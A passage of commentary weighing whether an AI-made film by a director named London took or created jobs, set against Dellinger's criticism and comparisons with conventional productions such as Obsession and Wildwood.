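Dellinger makes the jobs argument specifically against London's film. He writes that the directors of *Iron Lung*, *Obsession* and *Backrooms* "actually made something", because they hired actors, filmed on sets and employed costume artists, prop teams and set dressers. He contrasts London's film with *Wildwood*, a stop-motion feature that he says took hundreds of artists nearly two decades. The timeline must be exaggerated, since the novel *Wildwood* is based on came out in 2011, but stop-motion does require a lot of labor.

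London replies that his film employed about 31 people and that he could not have afforded to make it any other way. The second claim matters more, because if nobody would have paid for a conventional version, the film took no work from set dressers and gave writers, editors, composers and voice actors work they would not otherwise have had.

This is plausible for London's film. A story about people who change bodies, with a mollusk fighting in a metaverse, would cost a lot to shoot or animate conventionally. But Curry Barker made *Obsession* with actors and a crew for about $1 million, so a director with a large following can sometimes make a smaller film in the usual way. London already worked with AI and his producer is an AI company, so they probably never considered a version with sets and costumes, whatever the cost.

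The claim is hard to test without a published budget, but a rough calculation gives some idea of the labor involved. If all 31 people had worked full-time for a year at an average of $50,000, their pay alone would have been:

- 31 × $50,000 = $1.55 million

That is more than the whole budget of *Obsession*. The actual wage bill may have been much lower, because some people surely worked only a few days and wages differ between countries. But if London really employed most of the crew for a year on decent pay, the film was not especially cheap. If it was cheap, the figure of 31 people overstates how many jobs the film provided.

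The kind of work matters as well as the amount. The film still needed voice actors and sound artists, but it didn't need camera operators, set builders, costume makers or extras. A job for an editor in Romania doesn't help a costume maker in Los Angeles. Dellinger adds that an AI film can't make an unknown actor a star the way *Obsession* did for Inde Navarrette. Voice actors can become famous too, but so far most of the publicity has gone to Grimes, who was already famous and has only a cameo.

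Even if London is right about his own film, his argument doesn't cover productions that a studio could afford to shoot. On those, a small AI crew may replace a large conventional one, which would eliminate jobs. Inquisitr reports that CBS News found the prospect of doing more with fewer people excites some in Hollywood and terrifies others. Both groups are probably thinking of those larger productions. Popular AI suggests that producers may book actors for fewer days if they can generate the physical part of a role, but it cautions that one film is little evidence of how many jobs will change.

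AI films also don't need as many people as London used. Higgsfield said that 15 people made *Hell Grind* in 14 days, or 210 days of work if all of them worked every day. London's 31 people would have reached that total in a week. *Hell Grind* was badly written and its images often looked wrong, so the critics' reaction to it gives London some support for using a larger crew. But producers will have a commercial reason to hire that many people only if audiences notice the difference and pay for it.
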